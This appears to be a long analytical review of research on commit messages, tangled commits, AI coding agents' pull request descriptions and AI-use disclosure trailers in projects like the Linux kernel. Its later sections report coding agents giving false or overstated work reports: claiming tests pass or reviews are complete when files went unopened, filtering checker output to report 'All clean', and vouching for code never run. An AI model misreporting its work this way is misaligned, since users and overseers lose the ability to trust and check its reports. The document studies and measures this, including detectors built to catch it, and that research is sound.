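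| Function name | "Raise retry limit in download_file" | 381 | 61% |
| Purpose | "Raise upload retry limit to reduce server load" | 2,983 | 47% |

Omissions make up less than 1% of the false messages, so the test provides little evidence about attackers who don't mention the harmful part of a commit.

The researchers also needed accurate messages for the test, and couldn't assume that all the originals qualified. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write a message from each diff, and kept the original only if the two meant the same. This removed 17,840 of the 50,000 originals. Some were probably wrong, but others may have been accurate but given a reason for the change that nobody could have inferred from the diff. A similar check removed many of the false messages. The final test had 32,160 consistent commits and 19,967 inconsistent ones. The researchers inspected 700 of the supposedly false messages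 by hand and found that 694 were false.

Zhang and colleagues then tested six openly available models: DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-30B, gpt-oss-20B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Kimi-K2. Each model classified every commit five times, and the majority result counted. They report that, on average, the models flagged 85.95% of inconsistent commits (recall), were correct in 80.28% of their flags (precision), and let through 63.8% of consistent commits (specificity). They conclude that the models are better at recognizing inconsistent commits than consistent ones.

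The paper's detailed results point to the opposite conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B has a reported recall of 88.11%, but it detected only 16% to 32% of each kind of false message. The average, weighted by the number of messages of each kind, is 22.08%, exactly the model's reported specificity. The reported accuracy also fits only if recall and specificity are swapped, presumably because the calculation treated "consistent" as the result to detect. On this reading, the six models on average caught 63.8% of the inconsistent commits and accepted 85.95% of the consistent ones. The 80.28% is then the share of commits judged consistent that really were.

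### Why wrong purposes are hardest to detect

A model can often detect a wrong file name or operation by comparing words in the message with lines in the diff. For example, the word "remove" doesn't match a diff that only adds lines. But a false reason for the change may not contradict any line. A reader would question "Raise upload retry limit to reduce server load" only if they realized that more attempts usually mean more load.

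In one example from the Apache Doris project, the diff removed a debugging line. The false message described the removal correctly but said its purpose was to improve monitoring. The gpt-oss-20B model accepted this explanation, even when the researchers told it to reason step by step or gave it the surrounding code. The researchers looked up the original commit and found that the line could trigger a bug. The diff didn't contain that fact, so the model had no direct way to learn it. The information limit applies to checking messages as well as writing them, because a program that sees only the message and the diff has no independent evidence of the author's reason.

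Five of the six models detected wrong purposes less often when shown 20 extra lines of code around each change. Telling Kimi-K2 to reason step by step raised its detection rate for wrong purposes from 67% to 82%, but also raised its false alarm rate on consistent commits from 17% to 22%. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may reason better about whether a purpose is plausible, but they still can't rule out a plausible purpose that is false.

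The test probably makes a commit's purpose look easier to check than it is. It kept a false message only if the message Claude Sonnet 4 wrote from the diff alone matched the original, which favors commits whose purpose is fairly clear from the code.

### How many alarms would be correct

In this test, 38% of the commits were inconsistent. If false messages are much rarer in practice, most alarms will be false even with the same error rates. Let p be the share of inconsistent commits, r the share of those that a model flags, and f the share of consistent commits that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are correct is

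pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

This example assumes that 1.7% of changes are inconsistent, a figure taken from research on pull requests by coding agents. The results for 10,000 commits depend on which interpretation of the published rates is correct.

| | Rates as published | Rates with recall and specificity swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent commits flagged, out of 170 | 146 | 108 |
| Consistent commits flagged, out of 9,830 | 3,558 | 1,381 |
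| Share of alarms that are correct | 4% | 7% |

With the published rates, about 4% of the alarms would be correct. With the swapped rates, which fit the detailed results, a reviewer would check about 14 alarms to find one real mismatch and would still miss 62 of the 170 inconsistent commits. With the best combination in the study, gpt-oss-20B with one example of each kind of commit in its instructions, about 17% of the alarms would be correct.

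These are rough estimates. The share of mismatches may be very different in human commits than in agents' pull requests, and real mismatches may be easier or harder to detect than the ones Claude Sonnet 4 wrote. There could well be more false alarms in practice, because the test excluded many honest messages that give a reason the diff doesn't suggest. These checks may help people choose which commits to read first, but a project that automatically rejected every flagged commit would mostly reject honest ones.

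### Splitting a change by purpose

Estimates of how many commits are tangled vary widely, but a tool that reliably separated them would make both the messages and the diffs easier to check. Older tools mostly group edits that depend on each other in the code. *ATOMIZER* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong with a commit that made two edits connected in the code by a shared variable but with different purposes. One changed the variable's type to remove a warning, and the other corrected the name of a function.

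The tool Atomizer gives a language model four roles. The "Purifier" collects closely connected edits into small units and adds the unchanged lines needed to understand them. The "Profiler" works out what each unit changes, how this affects the program and why the developer probably did it. The "Grouper" puts units with similar purposes together, and the "Reviewer" looks for any unit that doesn't fit the rest of its group. If it finds one, the Grouper moves that unit and the Reviewer checks again, for up to three rounds.

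Researchers usually test such tools by combining several real commits and checking whether the tool can recover the originals. On C# commits made this way, Atomizer put 57.0% of the changed statements in the right group, compared with 50.5% for the best earlier tool. Without the Reviewer, its score fell to 51.2%. On a small set of real commits that experts had labeled, it scored 61.6% for C# and 64.7% for Java. With GPT-4o, it took about 48 seconds and cost about 5 cents per C# commit.

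Atomizer is better than its predecessors but still puts more than a third of the statements in the wrong group. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3 barely changed the result on the combined commits. Part of the problem may be the test, because the original developers' commits aren't the only sensible way to divide the code, and some of them may have been tangled too. The tool also has to infer each edit's purpose without an explanation from the author.

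### Splitting a change so that every commit runs

A sensible grouping can still produce commits that don't run, which are much less useful for bisection. Jiang and colleagues built RucTangle, the tool used in the bisection experiment described earlier, to avoid this. An AI agent reads the patch and the project, then proposes an ordered list of commits with a message for each. RucTangle applies the commits one at a time and checks after each whether the project still runs. If it doesn't, RucTangle first tries a different order, then asks the agent to revise the plan up to twice. If that fails, it merges neighboring commits until the result runs.

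The researchers compared it with four other methods on 131 patches that an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two of the methods were simple rules, one making a commit for each file and the other making a commit for each block of changed lines. The other two were Atomizer, which the researchers adapted to Python, and a tool called Armchr.

| Method | Average number of commits | Histories in which every commit runs | Tests that break temporarily |
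|---|---|---|---|
| One commit per file | 11.2 | 72.5% | 20.9% |
| One commit per block | 29.7 | 62.6% | 32.4% |
| Armchr | 6.5 | 79.4% | 16.4% |
| Atomizer | 7.5 | 73.8% | 20.7% |
| RucTangle | 8.6 | 100% | 1.7% |

RucTangle reaches 100% because it keeps merging commits until they run. Putting everything in one commit would also have achieved this, but RucTangle did so for fewer than 1% of the patches. The last column shows the average share of tests that pass in the final version but went from passing to failing at some point earlier. It is a fairer comparison because RucTangle never used test results to plan its commits.

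These results don't show that each commit has a single purpose. Jiang and colleagues measured that only indirectly, by checking whether newly passing tests were spread over several commits. RucTangle also did best on this measure, but a commit can make one test pass and still contain several unrelated edits.

They also tested whether the split histories helped other AI models repair patches that had broken existing tests. Besides the two models whose results improved in the main experiment, they tried four more on a sample of 150 patches. The success rate rose from 29.3% to 36.0% for MiMo-V2.6-Flash and from 50.0% to 53.3% for Qwen3.7-Flash. It stayed at 61.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and fell from 50.0% to 48.7% for GPT-6-Luna. With one attempt per patch, the smaller differences could easily be chance. GPT-6-Luna fixed the original failures more often with the split history, in 79.3% of cases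 rather than 70.7%, but it also broke other tests more often.

Some of the benefit probably came from the messages. In pydantic-xml, an agent had added a call that marked a piece of data as processed but also erased it before the program could read it. One repair attempt without the split history removed the call, which fixed the failing test but broke three others. In an attempt with the history, the model read in the commit message why the call was there, kept it and moved it to after the program reads the data, and all the tests passed.

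In the repair attempt mentioned earlier, a generated message led the agent to keep questioning the correct solution. A patch to the project poethepoet had deleted code that added line breaks to the help text, which made eight tests fail. RucTangle's message called the line breaks "redundant" on the false grounds that "callers already handle line breaks". The repairing model found the deletion and repeatedly proposed to undo it, but each time it went back to the message and questioned whether the tests were wrong instead. It reached its 80-step limit without changing the code. In a second attempt with the same message, the model raised similar doubts but eventually restored the deleted code and ran the eight tests, which all passed.

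## Coding agents that write both the change and its description

When our developer writes a message herself, a reviewer can compare it with the diff to catch a slip such as a retry limit of 50 instead of 5. This works because she bases the message on what she meant to do, not on the code.

When a coding agent writes both the change and the message, the same mistake can appear in both. Suppose a developer asks an agent to stop uploads from timing out, but it misreads the request and raises the retry limit for downloads. It then writes "Raise download retry limit to fix timeouts". The message matches the diff, but the change isn't what she asked for. A reviewer would have to compare the commit with her request to find the error, and that request may exist only in the session log, the record of the agent's prompts, commands and outputs.

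Agents often plan several steps, and an agent that writes its description from the plan may include steps it skipped. But an agent has also seen the request and the results of its own commands, so it can often give a reason for the change that a program with only the diff would have to guess.

### One collection behind many studies

Most of the evidence on how agents describe their changes comes from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The full collection has 932,791 pull requests, but researchers usually work with 33,596 from 2,807 fairly popular projects. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) reports that these date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they provide little evidence about the agents of late 2026.

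Codex wrote 65% of the 33,596 pull requests, so any average over the whole set mostly reflects Codex's work. The studies also overlap so much that agreement between two of them is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

### How much one message has to cover

Pham and Ghaleb found that the median pull request by an agent contains one commit, compared with two for humans, but about the same number of changed lines (90 and 88). This suggests that an agent's commit message typically has to cover more code than a human's.

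*Agentic Much?* compared individual commits in projects that had adopted coding agents. The median agent-assisted commit added 31 lines, while the median human commit added 11. A quarter of the assisted commits added at least 114 lines, compared with 41 for human commits. Both kinds of commit changed a median of two files.

Some of the difference comes from the kind of work. About 36% of the sampled commits by Claude Code added a feature, compared with 17% in an earlier study of human commits, and new features take more code than routine maintenance. Squash merges also inflate the figure for agents, because a squashed commit counts as assisted even if an agent wrote only a small part of it.

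These larger commits give each message more to leave out and make bisection less useful.

### A score for mismatched descriptions

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, tried to count the descriptions that don't match the code. They took 23,247 closed pull requests from AIDev and gave each a similarity score from 0 to 1:

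s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file-type part checks whether the diff includes the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests. The task-type part checks whether the wording suits the pull request's category, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 counts as high message-code inconsistency, or high MCI.

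The score finds descriptions of the wrong kind or size but misses most errors of detail. Suppose an agent raises the retry limit and writes "Fix upload timeouts and add tests", but adds no tests. If the file-type part is 0 and the other two are 1, the score is 0.6, just low enough to flag. If the agent writes that the new limit is 50 when the diff sets it to 5, all three parts can still be 1.

The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. To test it, two researchers labeled 600 pull requests by hand. The score had flagged 31 of these, and 23 of the 31 were misaligned, a precision of 74.2%. The sample had 42 misaligned descriptions in all, so the score's recall was 54.8%. Both percentages are rough because the counts are small. They may also be slightly high, because the researchers chose the threshold of 0.61 to give the best results on labeled data.

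The true share of mismatches is probably above 1.7%. If the precision and recall hold for the whole collection, the number of misaligned descriptions is

406 × 0.742 / 0.548 ≈ 550,

or 2.4%. But flagged cases were about three times as common in the hand-labeled sample as in the collection, so the recall may not carry over. Another way to estimate is to start from the 569 unflagged descriptions in the sample, of which 19 were misaligned. The same proportion of all the unflagged descriptions would bring the total to about 4.6%. Anything from 2% to 5% seems plausible, and this counts only clear mismatches, since the researchers treated partly aligned descriptions as aligned.

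They also tried an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. It flagged 60.0% of the pull requests, but only 8.3% of its flags in the hand-labeled sample were correct, so the high rate reflects the model's errors rather than the agents' behavior.

To find out what kinds of mismatch occur, the researchers sorted 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions into eight types. Three of them made up 86% of the cases:

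- 45.4% claimed changes that weren't in the diff
- 22.0% understated the scope, leaving out significant changes
- 18.8% had placeholder or boilerplate text

These shares depend on how the researchers found the cases. Of the 974 pull requests they read, 374 were included because the score had flagged them. The score is good at detecting mentions of tests that don't exist, but much worse at detecting that a long and accurate description leaves out one dangerous line.

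### The acceptance gap without Copilot

Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Gong and colleagues conclude that unreliable descriptions undermine trust in AI agents, but most of the gap in acceptance rates comes from Copilot.

| Agent | Flagged | Accepted if flagged | Accepted if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 of 2,675 | 3.4% | 59.4% |
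| OpenAI Codex | 128 of 16,779 | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Cursor | 31 of 682 | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Devin | 11 of 2,891 | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 of 220 | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| All five | 406 of 23,247 | 28.3% | 80.0% |
| All except Copilot | 172 of 20,572 | 62.2% | 82.5% |

Copilot supplied 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and projects accepted only 8 of them. The last row is recalculated from the published counts and rates. Without Copilot, the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to 20. Nearly all the remaining evidence for a gap comes from Codex, because the differences for Cursor, Devin and Claude Code could easily be due to chance.

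Unfinished work may explain much of Copilot's result. Claims about changes that weren't in the diff made up 74.0% of Copilot's mismatches. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress), "[Failed]" or "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent opens a pull request, describes its plan and then stops, the project will close the request because there is nothing to merge, and the reviewer's trust in the description will hardly affect the decision.

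The number of comments fits this explanation. Flagged pull requests received fewer comments on average (0.37) than the others (0.64), though the difference is small. People who felt misled might well have commented to say so, while abandoned work needs no discussion. Counting the empty diffs among Copilot's 234 cases would be a better test.

The gap persisted in a statistical model that controlled for the agent, the type of task, the number of files and the amount of code. But these controls did not include whether the agent had finished, and Copilot's cases could account for much of an average effect across agents.

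Copilot's record may also have changed. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, collected pull requests from popular Python projects up to November 2025. Those projects merged 874 of Copilot's 1,259 closed pull requests, or 69%, compared with about 55% in the data of Gong and colleagues. The two sets cover different projects, so the higher rate doesn't prove that Copilot improved, but the earlier figure may not be typical.

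Flagged pull requests also took longer to merge, averaging 55.8 hours compared with 16.0 for unflagged ones. A few very slow cases widen this gap. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 merged flagged pull requests, and those 112 averaged about 34 hours. The other three must have averaged around five weeks to raise the overall figure to 55.8 hours. A similar calculation for the unflagged pull requests lowers their average to about 13 hours, which leaves a gap about half as large in hours.

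### Descriptions that resemble the diff

Other studies of the same collection seem more reassuring. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by humans. It used CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, to measure how similar each description was in meaning to its diff. The average similarity was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for humans, out of a maximum of 1.

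These scores are less impressive than they look because almost all of them are high. The least similar description by an agent scored 0.72, and the middle half scored between 0.91 and 0.96. Pairing each description with the diff from an unrelated pull request would be a useful check. If those pairs also scored around 0.9, the measure would mostly reflect that both texts are about software. A simpler measure based on shared words gave averages of only 0.12 for agents and 0.10 for humans.

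The study also included only merged pull requests, which excludes 291 of the 406 that Gong and colleagues flagged. Including all 406 would barely have changed an average across 24,000, so the average similarity can be high even when several hundred descriptions are false.

Pham and Ghaleb looked at commit messages and descriptions separately, in samples of 647 pull requests by agents and 571 by humans. They had one model write a message from each diff and measured how closely the real message resembled it. The agents' messages were slightly closer, with a median similarity of 0.72 compared with 0.68 for humans. GPT-4o also rated the agents' messages higher for quality, but the median ratings were only 4 out of 10 for agents and 2 for humans.

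Humans scored slightly higher on pull request descriptions (0.88 compared with 0.86). The researchers conclude that agents are good at describing individual commits and weaker at summarizing a whole pull request. But they measured the quality of a description by its similarity to the commit messages, without using the code, so an agent that made the same false claim in both would score well. The comparison of commit messages favors those that stay close to the diff, and may penalize a message that adds a true reason not found there.

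### Complete messages and acceptance

If reviewers rely on messages, we might expect projects to accept changes with good messages more often. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) tested this with a classifier from Tian and colleagues that labels a message good if it describes both what changed and why. The table shows averages across types of task.

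| Agent | Good commit messages | Pull requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 68% | 66% |
| Cursor | 63% | 67% |
| Devin | 57% | 55% |
| GitHub Copilot | 41% | 45% |
| OpenAI Codex | 32% | 83% |

The researchers conclude that message quality and acceptance don't strongly align. This holds across all five agents only because of Codex, which had the worst messages and the highest acceptance rate. Among the other four, the agents with better messages also had more of their work accepted. Four agents are far too few to show whether the two are connected.

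About 98% of Codex's pull requests received no review comments, compared with 91% for the whole collection. The person who gave Codex the task may often have checked the result elsewhere and merged it without commenting. If so, anyone involved at the time may not have needed the message, although later readers still would.

In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) found that good commit messages went with lower acceptance. They applied the same classifier to 2,823 commit messages from 675 pull requests. Of the messages that explained both what changed and why, 45.6% belonged to accepted pull requests, compared with 58.0% of the rest.

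This result also depends on the mix of agents. Codex wrote many of the incomplete messages and had most of its work accepted, while Devin wrote many complete ones and had much of its work rejected. Without these two agents, the figures are 48% and 50%. The study also counted messages rather than pull requests, so a rejected pull request with 50 commits counts 50 times. The safest conclusion is that the study found no clear relationship.

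Acceptance of a pull request is a poor measure of whether the code or the message is right. Rabbi and colleagues ran a security scanner on the code before and after each change. The scanner found new problems in 12.4% of the Codex pull requests that projects had accepted, and in none of the 16 they had rejected.

### Missing, dissimilar and false

These studies measure different things, although they can all appear to measure whether agents' messages are reliable. Whether a message is complete is a separate question from whether it is true. The table shows possible messages for a commit that raises the upload retry limit from 3 to 5 because customers complained about timeouts.

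| Message | Gives what and why | Resembles the diff | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Change MAX_RETRIES from 3 to 5" | No, the reason is missing | Closely | Yes |
| "Customers on hotel Wi-Fi kept losing their files" | No, the change is missing | Hardly | Yes, if they said so |
| "Raise MAX_RETRIES from 3 to 50 to fix upload timeouts" | Yes | Closely | No |
| "Raise MAX_RETRIES from 3 to 5 to fix upload timeouts. All tests pass." | Yes | Closely | Depends on the tests |

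The classifier in the acceptance studies would reject the first two messages, which are true, and should accept the false one about a limit of 50. That message would probably also get a high similarity score, though a reader could catch the error by reading the diff. The diff alone isn't enough to check the last message, because any test run would have happened outside the commit.

### Claims that no diff can confirm

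A project can check an agent's claim that "all tests pass" by running the tests itself. If it doesn't, readers need the agent's session log to find out whether the agent ran them, on which version of the code, and with what result.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other AI agents, compared the coding agents' final reports with the logs. Nine reports conflicted with the logs, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. There were no conflicts in the 21 reports in which an agent admitted that it had failed or only partly finished. In four of the nine, the agent vouched for code that it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program worked on both development cases, but the file it submitted differed from every version it had run. The final diff would show that file accurately but would not reveal that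 the agent had never run it.

Even a true report that the tests passed may be weak evidence that the code works. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) measured how much of the agents' code the projects' existing tests ran in 4,882 pull requests from AIDev. The tests ran 61.5% of the executable changed lines in Java, but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines, so they could all pass even if the new code was broken.

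Agents can add their own tests, but in the Python pull requests that changed both code and tests, this increased coverage only 22.5% of the time. A test can also run a line without checking its result. For example, a test for the retry limit could simulate an upload but never check whether the file arrived, and would then fail only if the program crashed. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined 86,156 changes agents made to test files and concluded that counting test files greatly overstates how much they verify.

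Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports that agents gave real users in recorded coding sessions. They compared each report with the log of what the agent had done before writing it. In 162 reports, or 37%, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. This rate isn't comparable to the few percent of pull requests with mismatched descriptions, because a long report contains many claims and a single bad one was enough to count. The error rates that Yang and colleagues report for their detection software imply that about a fifth of the individual claims were unfaithful.

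They also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected. Most of them (69%) overstated what the agent had achieved, and these often appeared alongside real work:

- An agent ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded its work and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed.
- Another tested a plugin on its own with a simulated client and assured the user that the program would start without hanging. The test had passed, but the program hung as soon as the user tried it.
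- A third ran a code checker but kept only the output lines that contained the word "Checked". It reported "All clean", and a later check found a formatting error.

In the first two cases, the tests had passed, but a reader who confirmed this would still have been misled about the result.

Agents also misreport how much they have read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models tasks, such as a security audit, that required reviewing a set of files. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It falsely claimed a complete review in 53% of those runs and didn't mention the gap in another 28%. The test was lenient, since seeing one distinctive line of a file counted as opening it. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that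 had opened everything. A review usually changes no code, so there may be no diff to check such a claim against.

AI companies report the same problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards, which describe how it tests its models, now include measurements of false claims of completion in the Claude 5 family. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on unverified claims from subagents, the agents to which it delegates work. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors OpenAI found in coding work.

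Software can check many of these claims if it has the session log. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Given the same log and simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The researchers labeled the test reports themselves, and the detector looks for the types of error they had identified, so it may do worse on other reports.

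Logs don't always contain enough evidence to judge an agent's claim. When Yang and colleagues sorted the withdrawn claims, they had to set aside 56 of the initial 395 because the records didn't establish the state of the work at the time. The same log can also lead to different judgments. In one session, an agent reported that installing a package had created a file. The log showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the installation succeeded, and installation normally creates that file. The researchers accepted the claim, but their detector flagged it because the agent had never checked whether the file was there.

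## How commits record that an agent did the work

A session log can settle many claims about what an agent did, but someone reading a commit years later first needs to know that an agent was involved. Suppose our developer asks a coding agent to stop uploads from timing out. The agent raises the retry limit from 3 to 5, and a colleague reviews and approves the change. A month later the server is overloaded, and the company wants to know who wrote, requested and reviewed the change, and who is accountable for it. Git's author field holds only one name, so projects and toolmakers put the rest in trailers, but they disagree about which names go where.

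### Author, co-author or assistant

GitHub's cloud agent, Copilot, is listed as the author of every commit it makes, and the person who assigned the task is listed as co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*. The commits are also signed, which makes the author's name much harder to fake than one that Git copies from a settings file. "Co-author" is an odd term for the person, who may have written only one sentence of instructions.

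Since March 2026, these commits have also carried a trailer called `Agent-Logs-Url`, which links to the session log. The log includes what GitHub calls Copilot's "internal monologue" and the tools Copilot used to study the repository, make changes and check its work. A reviewer can follow the link to see whether the agent ran the tests.

Claude Code usually leaves the user as the commit's author and adds the trailer "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to the message. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to late 2025 in a very large archive of Git repositories. Only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%, had Anthropic's address in the author field. The rest were identifiable only from the text of the message.

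The Linux kernel's rules for AI-assisted contributions date from December 2025, according to the document's history log, and came out with version 7.0. *AI Coding Assistants*, the kernel documentation page that sets them out, forbids agents to add a Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally certify the right to submit code. The person who submits the patch must review all the generated code, check its license, sign off on it and take full responsibility. A separate trailer, Assisted-by, discloses the use of AI. It originally named the tool, the model and any special analysis programs, as in "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse".

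| Question about the commit | Linux kernel | Copilot cloud agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who typed the change? | Assisted-by shows that AI helped | The author field | The co-author trailer shows that AI helped |
| Who asked for it? | No separate field | The co-author trailer | Usually the author field |
| Who reviewed it? | Reviewed-by, if the reviewer gave one | No field | No field |
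| Who answers for it? | Signed-off-by | No field | No field |

By default, a commit from Copilot or Claude Code shows that AI took part but not whether a person checked the result. On GitHub, the pull request usually shows who reviewed the change, but that information is outside the commit. Projects that use either tool can add the kernel's trailers themselves.

### The dispute over Assisted-by

In July 2026, the kernel maintainer Christian Brauner proposed shortening the trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, argued that naming specific models gave software companies free advertising and told developers almost nothing useful. Reviewers who wanted to take extra care with AI-written code could still identify those patches from the shorter trailer.

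Jeff Layton of Red Hat wanted to drop the requirement altogether. Layton objected to the advertising, and added that many people didn't follow the rule and that nobody had said what the information was for.

Other developers wanted the trailer to record more detail. The kernel developer Jori Koolstra, whom Stoakes (2026) quotes in a reply, argued that what someone had used a language model for mattered more than whether they had used one. Code that a model wrote needs a different review from code whose commit message a model translated. Konstantin Ryabitsev had already taught an agent to write "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". Someone else in the discussion suggested a range of notes, the last of which was "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner doubted that anyone would enforce such detail across the whole kernel and suggested that each part of the project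 set its own rules.

They also disagreed about whether the disclosure belongs in the permanent history. Brauner considered it noise there, since it mainly helps people decide how closely to review a patch. In an email of 2 July, the developer Laurent Pinchart suggested putting it in the cover letter that introduces a series of patches, or below the three hyphens, where Git drops it. He pointed out that Kubernetes, a system for running software on many servers, requires contributors to disclose AI use but forbids them to do so in a trailer. Keeping the disclosure out of the commit works well for reviewers, but someone who traces a fault to the commit years later would have to search the old discussion to learn that an agent wrote it.

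The shorter trailer went into the documentation. Jonathan Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, reposted the proposal on 22 July. He was nervous about applying it without clear agreement, and said at least one maintainer was already deleting the trailers from patches. By 10 August, the new wording was in linux-next, where developers combine and test changes meant for the next kernel. A copy of the documentation in another developer's repository had the wording in September, so it had probably reached the main kernel by then.

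Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that about 30 leading kernel developers met in Prague on 8 October and agreed to abandon the short-lived Assisted-by trailer. Of the 18,533 non-merge commits made for version 7.3 by then, only 1,884, or about 10%, had the trailer. The true share of AI-assisted work is surely much higher. One maintainer guessed that around 90% of contributors now use language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others didn't disclose their use because they feared a backlash.

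At that rate, a missing trailer tells a reviewer very little. Suppose that half of the commits were AI-assisted and that nobody added the trailer falsely. A reviewer who knew this would start with a 50% chance that a given commit involved AI. After seeing that it had no trailer, the chance would be

(0.50 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 44%.

The trailer was still informative when it appeared. One developer at the meeting continued to find it useful, and someone in the July discussion had defended it as a clear way to learn whether a contributor admits to using AI. But it mostly identified people who followed the rules, and their patches are probably not the ones that most need extra scrutiny.

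Pinchart objected mainly that a rule makes the project's expectations clear even if some people ignore it. He argued that the kernel project has always had contributors who cheat and has always rejected their work. He also worried that without any rule, submitters would refuse to answer maintainers' questions about AI. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, replied that it doesn't forbid tools and that contributors need to understand their code, however they produced it.

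These arguments partly address different questions, because asking someone to disclose a tool doesn't forbid using it. But Torvalds also thought many people were ashamed to admit using AI, and that a mandatory label might deter them. If he is right, the label discourages honest disclosure.

The day after the meeting, Levin, who had written the original rules, posted a patch to remove the requirement. In mid-October, several prominent maintainers supported the patch, but it wasn't yet part of the kernel, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*. Contributors still have to sign off on their patches and take responsibility for them.

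That same week, Torvalds disclosed more than the trailer required. In the description of a series of patches, he explained that Claude Code had produced the code, the test programs, the review and the first draft of the text under his direction. Readers could therefore see that the same tool wrote and reviewed the code, which "Assisted-by: LLM" would not have shown.

### Commits without a signature

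Users of coding agents can often switch the disclosure off. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code lets users replace its commit attribution with any text they like, and that Cursor lets users and administrators disable its trailer. The editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for adding Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases. A drop in commits that name Copilot could therefore mean that fewer people used it, or that Microsoft changed a setting.

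The traces also depend on how people use an agent. Khosravani and Mockus compared their results with AIDev, the collection of pull requests used in most studies of the descriptions agents write. Codex has by far the most pull requests in AIDev, but they could attribute only 843 commits to it. Claude Code dominates among commits but hardly appears in AIDev, which missed 79% of the projects where they found Claude Code. Conclusions about "coding agents" may therefore describe different tools depending on which source they come from.

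Without a signature, it can be impossible to tell how much of a change AI wrote. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that AI had only completed lines as he typed. More than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment, but nothing in the commits could show who was right.

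### Recognizing an agent from its commits

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software can identify agents' commits after someone removes the signatures. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 repositories, including about 170,000 by five agents: Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules. They deleted the agents' names and other giveaways, trained several detectors on the rest, and tested each one on repositories it hadn't seen.

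The clearest difference was in message length. In the typical repository, the median message by Claude Code had 73 words, compared with 10 for humans working in the same period. The differences in the code were much smaller.

A detector gives each commit a score, and a higher score means that an agent is more likely to have written it. Researchers often summarize how well such scores work with the area under the curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen agent commit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one:

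AUC = P(agent's score > human's score),

with ties counting half. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The best detector in the main test reached 0.859, so it ranked about six out of seven such pairs correctly.

A maintainer's task differs from telling which of two commits an agent made, because she gets a long list of mostly human commits. She needs to know the detector's precision, the share of flagged commits that really came from agents, and it was only 33.2%. Agents had made 5.9% of the commits in the test, and the detector found about half of those. The table applies these results to 10,000 commits, first with the test's share of agent commits and then with agents making half, assuming the detector's error rates stay the same.

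| | Agents make 5.9% of commits | Agents make 50% of commits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent commits flagged | 293 of 590 | 2,485 of 5,000 |
| Human commits flagged | 590 of 9,410 | 313 of 5,000 |
| Precision | 33% | 89% |

In both columns, the AUC would be 0.859 and the detector would wrongly flag only about 6% of the human commits. If the study's labels are right, a project that used this detector to enforce a ban on AI would mostly accuse people who had followed the rule.

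The study contains a real example of the same effect. One detector, trained on commits from June 2025 and never updated, had a precision of 2.8% for Claude Code at first and 32% later. Its precision rose because Claude Code's share of the commits had grown from 0.3% to 10.8%, which made a flag more likely to be correct by chance. The detector had not become better at recognizing Claude Code's commits, and it never found more than 9.1% of them in any month.

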